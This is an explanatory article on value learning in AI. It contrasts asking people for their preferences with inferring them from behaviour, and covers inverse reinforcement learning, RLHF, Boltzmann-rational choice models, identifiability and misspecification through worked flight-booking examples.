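# Asking people for their preferences or inferring them from behaviour: value learning from human feedback

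## What is the difference between asking for preferences and inferring them?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how a system can find out what people want. The system, called the *learner*, might be a household robot, a chatbot or a booking agent. It can ask people questions, such as which of two flights they would rather take, or it can look at their behaviour, such as the flights they booked last year, and infer the preferences that would explain it.

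People need such systems because they are bad at writing down what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. This instruction leaves out some of what the traveller wants, so the agent may follow it and still pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out. The ticket may also be non-refundable.

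### Reward functions, policies and kinds of evidence

The learner is trying to find a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk. The robot might get positive reward for coming close to the object and negative reward for hitting obstacles. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "go around the cup if it is in the way". Given a reward function, a learner can work out a policy by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

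Copying a person's policy without learning a reward function is sometimes good enough, but a reward function can still apply when the situation changes. A system that has learned that a commuter prefers short trips without tolls can use that preference in another city, where a copy of the commuter's route would be useless.

A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing a task, which the learner takes as evidence of what the person values. A *comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two options is better. A *query* is any question the learner puts to the person about preferences. Many queries ask for a comparison, but Bıyık also studies queries in which the person moves a slider to show how much they prefer one option, picks the best of several, or ranks them all. A *clarifying question* is a query about a request the person has already made ("do you mind a stopover?"). A *correction*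 is what a person says or does to change the system's action after it has acted, such as cancelling the booking or pushing a robot's arm aside.

### Where the two approaches came from

Economists made a similar distinction long before AI researchers did. Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938 as a way to work out what consumers prefer from what they buy. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, distinguish revealed preference data, which come from choices in actual markets, from stated preference data, which come from choices in a survey. Governments use both to value things that are not sold in markets. In the UK government's paper on valuation techniques, stated preference methods use questionnaires to find out what people would pay for an outcome, and revealed preference methods use people's behaviour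 in a related market (house prices near a noisy road would be a typical case).

The meanings of *stated preference* and *revealed preference* have shifted a little in value learning. A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply they want, given assumptions about how they choose. A person who answers "flight A or flight B?" is arguably both stating and revealing a preference. Ellis and Huang classify the choices in their experiment as revealed preferences, but the experimenters set the 13 pairs of lotteries, and the subjects knew that an AI agent would act on their choices. Someone who distinguishes market data from survey data might well call the same choices stated preferences. Whether a person chose or described what they wanted is therefore a separate question from whether somebody asked them.

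In AI, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the standard treatment of *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. They gave two algorithms for a learner that knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic case of a learner that has seen only a finite number of runs. In every case, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they had to add rules of thumb for choosing among them.

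Learning from comparisons has a separate history. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, two groups who independently proposed in 2011 to infer the objective from judgements like "this run was better than that one" instead of from numerical rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the idea up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to cover tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human body.

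In their set-up, a person watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or marks them as equal or impossible to compare. A neural network learns to predict these judgements by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. Meanwhile, the learner trains its policy to maximise this predicted reward, which produces new clips for the person to judge. With hundreds or thousands of judgements per task, the system learned Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, as well as a backflip, for which there was no obvious reward function. Developers of large language models later used the same basic method, with pairs of text outputs in place of clips, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

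### Every piece of evidence as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a good reason to think that answers need interpreting, just as behaviour does. It treats every piece of evidence about a person's preferences as a choice from a set of options. A person who answers a comparison picks one of two options. A person who gives a demonstration picks one of all the ways they could have done the task, even if they never thought of it like that. A person who switches a robot off picks "off" over leaving it alone.

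To learn from a person's choice, the learner has to know what the options were and translate each one into behaviour that has a reward. Jeon and colleagues call this translation *grounding*, and their clearest example is the off switch. Pressing the button has no reward in itself, so the learner has to consider what the robot does in each case. If the person presses it, the robot does what it has done so far and then stays put. If not, the robot carries on with its plan. The learner can then treat a button press as a preference for the first course of action over the second.

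The learner also needs a *response model*, an assumption about how a person's values produce their actions or answers. The usual one is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better options more often.

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $c$ is the option the person picked, and $r(c)$ is the reward of what that option leads to. $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks options with high reward. At $\beta = 0$ they pick at random. In the limit of large $\beta$, they always pick the best option, so each choice puts a hard constraint on the reward function, which must give the chosen option at least as much reward as every other option.

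Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one with the fewest added assumptions, for someone whose choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward available. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$. The formula is therefore a sensible default for a learner that knows little else about how the person chooses, but the derivation is not evidence that people do choose this way. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, which Christiano and colleagues used to fit their comparisons. They liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

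The learner then updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid r, C) \, P(r)$$

After observing a person's choice, the learning system assigns each reward function a probability proportional to its previous probability times the probability that someone with that reward function would have made that choice.

### The cheap flight

Suppose that a traveller cares mainly about price or mainly about time, and the learner starts with even odds. A booking tool shows a cheap slow flight and a fast expensive one, and the traveller takes the cheap one. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let the flight that suits the traveller be worth 2 more to them than the other. If price is what matters, the probability of the cheap pick is

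$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88,$$

and if time is what matters it is 0.12. So the belief that this traveller cares mainly about price becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$$

That is a large change from one booking, but it still leaves about a one in eight chance that the traveller cares about time and chose out of character. A second cheap booking of the same kind would raise the belief to 0.98, if the two choices are independent given the traveller's values. If the second booking were the fast flight instead, the belief would return to 0.50.

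Now suppose the tool showed only the cheap flight. If we ignore the option of staying home, both kinds of traveller book it with probability 1, so the booking carries no information and the belief should stay at 0.50. But the log entry is the same as when both flights were shown. A learner that has the log without the search results can't distinguish the two cases, and if it assumes both flights were shown, it will wrongly raise the belief to 0.88.

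Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of mistake. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. When Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, the typical error did not change what the learner did. In the worst cases, though, the learner could infer the opposite of the true preferences.

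Suppose the learner asks, "Does price or time matter more to you?", and the traveller says price. Under the same response model and the same gap of 2, the belief again goes to 0.88. An answer is therefore better evidence than a purchase only if people's answers reflect their preferences more reliably than their bookings do, or if the learner is surer of what the options were.

People also make mistakes when they answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person responds at random 10% of the time, reasoning that human raters make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. In the flight example, this assumption means the answer takes the belief to 0.84 instead of 0.88, and no single answer could take it past 0.95, however strongly the traveller felt.

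The standard reading of comparisons also has no explicit model of attention, so the learner treats the person as having weighed every difference between the two options. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this by using a separate $\beta$ for each feature in each query, set to zero for any feature the person did not attend to. This seems to me the right way to account for choices between flights too. If a traveller says "the cheap one" without noticing its eleven-hour layover, that choice should not count as evidence that they prefer layovers.

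### Who sets the options, and whom the choice is for

A learner that asks people for their preferences writes the options itself, so the options are known and it can pick the pair that would be most informative. If it infers preferences from behaviour instead, circumstances set the options and it has to estimate what they were.

Asking also has drawbacks. According to Jeon and colleagues, a person giving a demonstration searches through a vast range of possibilities on the learner's behalf, so one demonstration can rule out many more reward functions than one comparison can. Bıyık likewise considers comparisons less informative, because they establish only that some options are better than others. A learner that writes the options can also leave out the one that matters. For example, a traveller's choice between two flights won't show that they would rather take the train.

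The other difference is whether the person is acting to inform the learner. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a learner that knows people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who is just going somewhere, is equally likely to take either. A "pedagogic" person, who is trying to teach the learner, always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

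Now the person keeps to the pavement. Suppose two learners see this, and both start from even odds that the grass is off limits and assume that nobody walks on forbidden grass. They should reach different conclusions because they assume the person has different purposes. The learner that takes the person as literal should believe with probability two thirds that the grass is off limits, while the learner that takes them as a teacher should be certain of it.

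A learner can mistake a literal person, who isn't trying to teach, for a teacher, or mistake a teacher for a literal person. Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake never leads to a better result than the second in any task where the person and the learner share one payoff. The proof assumes that the learner responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes, and that a person who tries to teach does at least as well as one who doesn't.

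They then tested this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles that could be safe or lose them points. Some played only for their own score, and others knew that another person would learn from their route. The learner that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't than the literal learner did with people who were. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal learner even with people who were trying to teach. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and found some evidence for this. So a learner probably shouldn't rely much on the assumption that a person is teaching it, unless there is good reason to believe so.

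### From logs to instructions

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. Among these are the person's intent, whether they express themselves deliberately, and whether they volunteer the feedback or respond to a query. The main kinds of evidence run roughly from passive observation to direct communication:

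| Evidence | In the flight example | Options the person chose from | Acting to inform the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Last year's bookings | Whatever the site showed at the time | No |
| Demonstrations | The traveller books a trip to show how they do it | Every booking they could have made | Often |
| Corrections | The traveller swaps the learner's booking for a later flight | Every change they could have made, or none | Partly; mostly they want to fix the trip |
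| Ratings | Two stars out of five | The points on the scale | Yes |
| Comparisons | "A rather than B" | The two flights the learner offered | Yes |
| Written instructions | "Cheapest flight, no overnight stops" | Anything they could have written | Yes |

The order is loose because a rating can be either a reply to a query or an unprompted complaint, and Metz and colleagues point out that these should be interpreted differently. People who bother to click thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply tend to feel strongly about it, and when feedback is optional, silence may mean agreement. Jeon and colleagues also cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so a two-star rating may mean "worse than I expected" rather than "bad".

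Written instructions are the most deliberate evidence in the table, but they still need a lot of interpretation because the person could have written almost anything. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A learner that considers what else the person could have said will infer that they didn't want this. The same reasoning helps with "the cheapest flight", since someone willing to accept any layover to save a few dollars might be expected to mention it.

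A learner that accepts several kinds of evidence can also learn from the person's choice of which kind to give, which Jeon and colleagues call the *meta-choice*. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm or told it what to do, that suggests the robot was about to do something worse than a small correction could fix.

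## What can observed behaviour show about what a person values?

Behaviour is the easiest evidence for a learner to get. People book flights, cook dinner and drive to work anyway, so records of what they did are plentiful and require no extra effort from them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman note in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) that social networking sites already use people's past behaviour to choose which stories, advertisements and contacts to show them.

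Behaviour can also reveal values that people would struggle to put into words. Few travellers could say what an hour of their time is worth. But someone who pays $80 more to arrive two hours earlier has shown that an hour was worth at least $40 to them that day, provided they saw both flights and compared them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that engineers have learned reward functions from demonstrations for tasks where good ones are hard to write by hand, such as helicopter aerobatics, and that biologists have used the same methods on animals, which can't answer questions.

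### Working backwards from behaviour

There are many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but a typical Bayesian one goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the environment: the situations the person can be in, what they can do in each, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and how much less a reward counts if it comes later.
2. List candidate reward functions and give each a starting probability.
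3. For each candidate, use the response model to work out what a person with that reward function would do.
4. Compare these predictions with what the person did, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

In a task with several actions, the value of each action includes everything it leads to. A traveller who takes a taxi to a distant airport may dislike the taxi and want the flight, so in step 3 the learner has to work out whole plans.

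That step also introduces most of the assumptions about the person. Skalse and Abate identify three standard response models. In one, the person always acts optimally, and in another they are Boltzmann-rational. The third, *maximal causal entropy*, also favours plans that leave room for error, such as taking a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with tight connections.

A person's reward function is *identifiable* from one kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would be enough to determine it. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable from behaviour. For example, someone whose reward function gives every outcome zero doesn't care what happens, so every policy is optimal for them. A learner that assumes only that behaviour is optimal can therefore never rule out this reward function.

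### Ambiguity that does no harm, and ambiguity that more observation removes

Amin and Singh (2016) divided the ambiguity into two kinds, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) summarise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. One kind concerns the units of value. Adding 5 to the value of every flight, or doubling every value, leaves the flights in the same order. For a Boltzmann-rational traveller, behaviour alone can't separate the scale of the rewards from $\beta$, the reliability of their choices. Someone who takes the cheap flight 88% of the time might value it 2 more than the fast one with $\beta = 1$, or 1 more with $\beta = 2$. A learner can book flights for them without determining which is true.

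The other kind of ambiguity can do harm, but observing the person in more environments removes it. Suppose a traveller values taking the train at 7 but always flies from the local airport, where 90% of flights are on time. They might value an on-time flight at 10 and a late one at 0, which makes a flight worth 9 on average. Or they might value an on-time flight at 8 and a late one at 18, because they love airports. That also averages 9, so bookings from this airport can't show which explanation is right, however many we observe.

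Now the traveller moves to a city where half of all flights are late. The flight is worth 5 to them if they dislike delays, so they should take the train, but 13 if they love delays, so they should fly. The learner would learn a lot from observing one trip from the new airport, but if it has to book that trip itself, it has no evidence about which preference the traveller has.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a person is Boltzmann-rational, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all policies in the same order in the environment where the learner inferred it. The remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless if the learner uses the inferred reward function only in that environment. Skalse and Abate also prove that in an environment where actions lead to outcomes with even slightly different probabilities, this guarantee fails and the inferred reward function can be as wrong as their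 measure of error allows. This weakens the case for learning a reward function instead of copying a policy.

Amin and Singh propose addressing this ambiguity by observing optimal behaviour across a class of environments that covers every possible way for actions to lead to outcomes. Nobody can watch a person in all of those environments, but a few well-chosen ones would probably remove most of the ambiguity that matters, as the second airport does here.

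### Any behaviour fits any values

Both kinds of ambiguity arise even when the person chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a third, which arises because the learner doesn't know how well the person chooses.

They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's habits, mistakes and biases, so it plays the role of the response model. The policy $\pi$ is what comes out when the planner is applied to the reward function:

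$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict what they would do in every situation. But for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the person in more environments won't help, because the learner already knows what they would do there.

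Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest flight, however long it takes. The table compares the explanation a friend of the traveller might give with three others that are especially awkward because they are easy to construct.

| Explanation | What the traveller values | How they choose | What a helpful assistant would book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | They book the cheapest flight and would do so whatever they wanted | Any flight |
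| Greedy planner, matching reward | 1 for the flight they book, 0 for any other | They take the option with the highest immediate reward | The cheapest flight |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative reward | −1 for the flight they book, 0 for any other | They take the option with the lowest immediate reward | Any flight except the cheapest |
| A friend's explanation | Money, but short trips more | They look at the price and overlook the layover | The fast flight, if the extra cost is modest |

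In symbols, the first three rows are $(p_\pi, 0)$, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. All four rows predict the same bookings, but the person would need very different help depending on which row describes them.

How badly could a learner do if it knew nothing about the planner? Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied learners with corrupted reward signals. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best reward available and the reward the policy actually gets. Whatever policy the learner follows, there is some reward function for which

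$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R'} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R'),$$

so its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

A choice between two flights shows where the half comes from. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to book a flight worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which has a regret of 2. If the learner has no idea which flight is better, its safest option is to toss a coin, which has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum. Any other odds would do worse if the flight they favoured turned out to be the bad one.

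This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including ones no human has ever had. Observation alone can't guarantee that an assistant will do better than half as badly as possible, but a real assistant won't necessarily do that badly.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. A learner might be able to do the same. That preference might exclude the explanation that someone hates every flight they book, which sounds contrived.

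Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out the three odd pairs of planner and reward function. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (Kolmogorov complexity). Applying the planner to the reward function must reproduce the traveller's bookings, so no pair that explains them can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three odd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. If a program of 1,000 lines reproduces everything the traveller does, a few extra lines turn it into "wants nothing and runs this program" or "wants whatever this program does". These pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.

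The friend's explanation probably needs a longer program, because a realistic planner has to describe people's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the account would have to adopt one view. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation, which is more or less what the learner lacks.

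Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward function describes a person who wants the opposite of what they really want, but is so bad at getting it that they behave in exactly the same way. This description takes only a few extra symbols, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably separate a person's values from their exact opposite. Such a preference is usually formalised by halving an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so even ten bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. But which version gets the extra bits can depend on the programming language, and the choice of language is not evidence about the traveller.

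Armstrong and Mindermann also consider several ways to repair the idea:

- The learner could count running time as well as length. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself, so it survives, and a small change to the programs rescues the other two pairs.
- It could limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. That fails because each odd pair has one part that is trivially simple.
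- It could require both parts to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but mixtures of them would pass, such as a traveller who wants nothing on weekdays and wants whatever they do at weekends.

### Assumptions that have to come from somewhere else

They propose giving the learner *normative assumptions*, which it can't deduce from observation, about what people value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

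People evidently have such assumptions. We judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time, and we often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation.

One of their examples shows how easily these assumptions go unnoticed. A poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both predict the call. An observer could look at other hands, especially ones where she knew what he held. But if the observer sees her call with a sure winner and concludes that she wants to win, that conclusion already assumes she is trying to get what she wants.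 If the observer could see her reasoning, knowing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner would help, although they would still have to work out which part of her reasoning was which.

In practice, the theorem hardly matters for the stranger rows of the table. A traveller who hates every flight they book would have to be perfectly competent at getting the opposite of what they want. Any sensible designer will assume that people do better than that, without needing proof from behaviour. The theorem matters much more when two explanations are both believable, such as that the traveller accepts long layovers or that they overlook them. A designer who treats the traveller's choices as rational has assumed the first explanation, possibly without noticing.

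### How wrong can the assumptions be?

A designer who has to make some assumptions needs to know how accurate they must be. Every real response model has some *misspecification*, which is a mismatch between the model and how the person acts. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mismatches the standard models tolerate, assuming the learner has unlimited data.

Their most encouraging result concerns a learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. Such a learner can find the optimal policy as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in each situation, the best actions are the ones they take most often. Their behaviour doesn't have to follow the exact Boltzmann formula. This normative assumption is fairly weak and seems likely to hold for many everyday choices.

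But the guarantee covers only the best option. Suppose a traveller prefers flight A to B and B to C, but books A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%, because the website lists C near the top of the page. The learner correctly infers that A is best, but if A sells out, it will book C, the traveller's last choice. Skalse and Abate show that a learner can get the whole ranking of policies right only if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational, and that the learner can safely be wrong only about $\beta$.

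A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour does worse because it tolerates no misspecification. It also learns less, even when its assumption is true. If someone always books the best flight, their choices never show how they would rank the others. Occasional mistakes gradually reveal the whole ranking, provided the person makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

### When people make the same mistake repeatedly

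The weak assumption fails when the most common choice is the wrong one. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets smoking. A learner that treats departures from the optimal policy as random noise would infer that this person prefers smoking to not smoking, and would predict their behaviour very well. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the learner has identified what the person values.

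Evans and colleagues deal with this by building particular failings into the response model. One is ignorance, as when someone goes to a restaurant without knowing that it has closed. Another is a kind of impatience called *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But if the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the values are about $3.23 and $3.44, so they prefer to wait for the $110, then change their mind on day 30 and take the $100.

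People can also differ in whether they foresee this. In the main example, a hungry person walks across a grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A *naive* diner sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* diner knows this would happen and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The naive diner's walk makes little sense on the usual assumptions, because someone who wanted the café would have gone there and someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the closer branch.

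The learner applies Bayes' rule to every combination of values, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of diner to find which ones explain the walk. For the naive walk, it infers either that the diner's choices are very random or that the diner is naive and prefers the café to the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

In the most striking case, the diner takes three walks, ending up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the longer route. A standard learner infers that the diner prefers doughnuts, while the learner with hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% said the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven percentage points either way, which is compatible with an even split. The result suggests that people don't just count visits, but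 it is weak evidence that they lean towards the café as the diner's preference.

In another experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested the diner preferred the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the naive walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the sophisticated one. Other participants, who saw no earlier walks, more often suggested that the diner didn't know about the closer branch or just liked the farther one better. The learner also ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation in this case. Its explanations matched the participants' fairly well, and both included several believable explanations for one short walk.

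These experiments test whether the learner reasons as people do, but they can't test whether it is right, because the diner is fictional and has no true preferences to check against. The model also makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted value of a meal as what the diner really wants, and the choice at the shop door as a lapse. Someone else could say that the diner really wants doughnuts and only likes to think of themselves as a person who eats at vegetarian cafés. The diner's walks don't show which interpretation is right. If a smoker says they regret smoking, that is some further evidence of what they want, but it comes from what they say rather than from their behaviour.

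### Small errors about patience

The standard response models all assume *exponential* discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in this factor, which represents the person's impatience, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. However close the assumed factor is to the true one, the resulting error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 two reward functions are nearly unrelated. Tiny errors in the learner's beliefs about where actions lead can have the same effect.

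Suppose a reward function gives a traveller a bonus of 990 for arriving at a stopover and takes away 1,000 one step later, when they leave. If the traveller discounts by 0.99 per step, the later loss is worth 990 at the moment of arrival and cancels the bonus exactly, so the traveller behaves just like someone who is indifferent to the stopover. If the discount factor is 0.98 instead, the loss is worth only 980 and the stopover gains a net value of 10. The difference between the two flights in the earlier examples was worth only 2, so a change of 0.01 in the discount factor is enough to decide the booking. With larger bonuses, even smaller errors in the discount factor would matter.

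The example also suggests that the result may be less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on reward functions with enormous bonuses that penalties offset almost immediately. A learner could reasonably treat such reward functions as very unlikely. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about a related result, that slightly wrong observations of the policy lead to large errors. Their proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which they also expect to be rare. They suggest restricting the set of reward functions, but give only preliminary results on how much this would help.

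The experimental evidence is a little more reassuring. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong response models can cause large errors in practice, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Modelling well-documented failings such as hyperbolic discounting therefore seems worthwhile, even though no model will be exact. Another option is to learn the response model from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried this.

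### People who are still learning

All of this work assumes that the person's way of choosing stays the same while the learner watches. But people often act before they know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that thrillers are their favourite. They ask what an observer could infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed each film.

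What an observer can infer from behaviour depends on how the person learns. In one version, the observer knows only that the person has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that the average gap between their choices and the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what the person likes best by assuming it is whatever they chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the person's own total loss from learning. In a task with many situations, the observer applies the rule to each situation separately, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

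Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the observer can't, in general, learn the rest of the reward function. A viewer who chooses a thriller every night from the start might love thrillers and dislike everything else, or might like all genres equally. The viewer makes the same choices and has no regret in either case, so any guess about how much they like comedies will be badly wrong in one of the two cases, however many nights the observer watches.

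In the other version, the person is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimate of what they like, which gets closer to the truth over time. The observer can then recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by counting choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a viewer picks 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries over 100 nights. The observer infers that a thriller is worth $\ln(70/20) \approx 1.25$ more than a comedy, and a comedy $\ln(20/10) \approx 0.69$ more than a documentary. Early experiments distort these counts, but their effect shrinks as the viewer's estimate settles. If the viewer learns reasonably fast, the observer's average error goes to zero too.

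This guarantee requires the observer to know $\beta$ and the person to try every option at least once, and the bound becomes very loose if the person rarely chooses some options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer only conjectures for two other measures of error. They also point out that real people with limited abilities don't fit the Boltzmann model, and that knowing only someone's favourite option may be of little use once the environment changes.

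Earlier simulations suggest that it matters a lot whether the observer allows for the possibility that the person is still learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) used a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so an observer that knew nothing would give the true one a probability of 4%. When the simulated person was still learning but the observer made the usual assumption that they weren't, that probability was barely higher after 181 demonstrations. An observer that assumed the right general kind of learning, but got one of its settings wrong, usually did much better. In one typical case, it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for most of the settings tested.

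They also found that someone who is learning can sometimes reveal more than someone who isn't. In the simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana at random. An experienced person knows that the buttons make no difference, so their choices reveal nothing. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples, while one who switches probably wanted a banana. In the grid, the person who was still learning revealed more when choices were fairly random, and the experienced person revealed more when choices were more reliable.

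When the observer wrongly assumed that the person had finished learning, the earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. Giles and Chan see this as a good reason to let people practise a task before recording them, as researchers commonly do. An assistant that learns from someone's first few weeks with a new travel website has that practice period in its data, so it should probably give those early bookings less weight.

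## What do answers add, and how can they be misread?

A traveller's bookings cover only the trips they took, from the airports they used, at the prices they saw. Queries can cover situations that haven't happened yet, such as what the traveller would want if an airline cancelled their connection at midnight. The learner then has the answer before it's needed. Queries can also cover tasks that people can't do themselves, since most passengers could say which of two landings they preferred even though few could land a plane.

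A question can also resolve what bookings leave ambiguous. Asking "Would you rather your flight left on time or two hours late?" would probably show whether the traveller who always flew from a punctual airport hates delays or loves them.

### What unlimited answers could settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much more a learner with unlimited data can establish from answers than from behaviour. For each kind of data, the paper groups together reward functions if people who held them would produce exactly the same data, so that the learner could never tell which one was true. This grouping is called the *invariance partition* of that kind of data, and the smaller its groups, the more informative the data.

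Take a person who is Boltzmann-rational, and suppose the learner knows how they would act in every situation. Two kinds of change to their reward function would still be invisible. One is *redistribution*, which moves reward among the possible results of an action but keeps the average the same. The traveller who loves delays is an example, because a flight from the punctual airport is worth 9 on average either way. The other is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back when the person leaves:

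$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action the person takes in situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that results, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ is a function that assigns a number to each situation. The stopover with a bonus of 990 and a later penalty of 1,000 is an example, with $\Phi = 1{,}000$ at the stopover and $\gamma = 0.99$.

Comparisons can remove both ambiguities. If the learner shows the traveller a clip of a late flight and a clip of a punctual one, the answer reveals whether the traveller hates delays or loves them. A clip that ends at the stopover includes the bonus but not the penalty, so the person's answers would reveal the bonus. If they compare only complete trips, the bonus and penalty cancel and that ambiguity remains.

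The table gives the exact results. "Noisy" means the person follows the Boltzmann formula and the learner knows $\beta$. "Noiseless" means the person always picks the better option.

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
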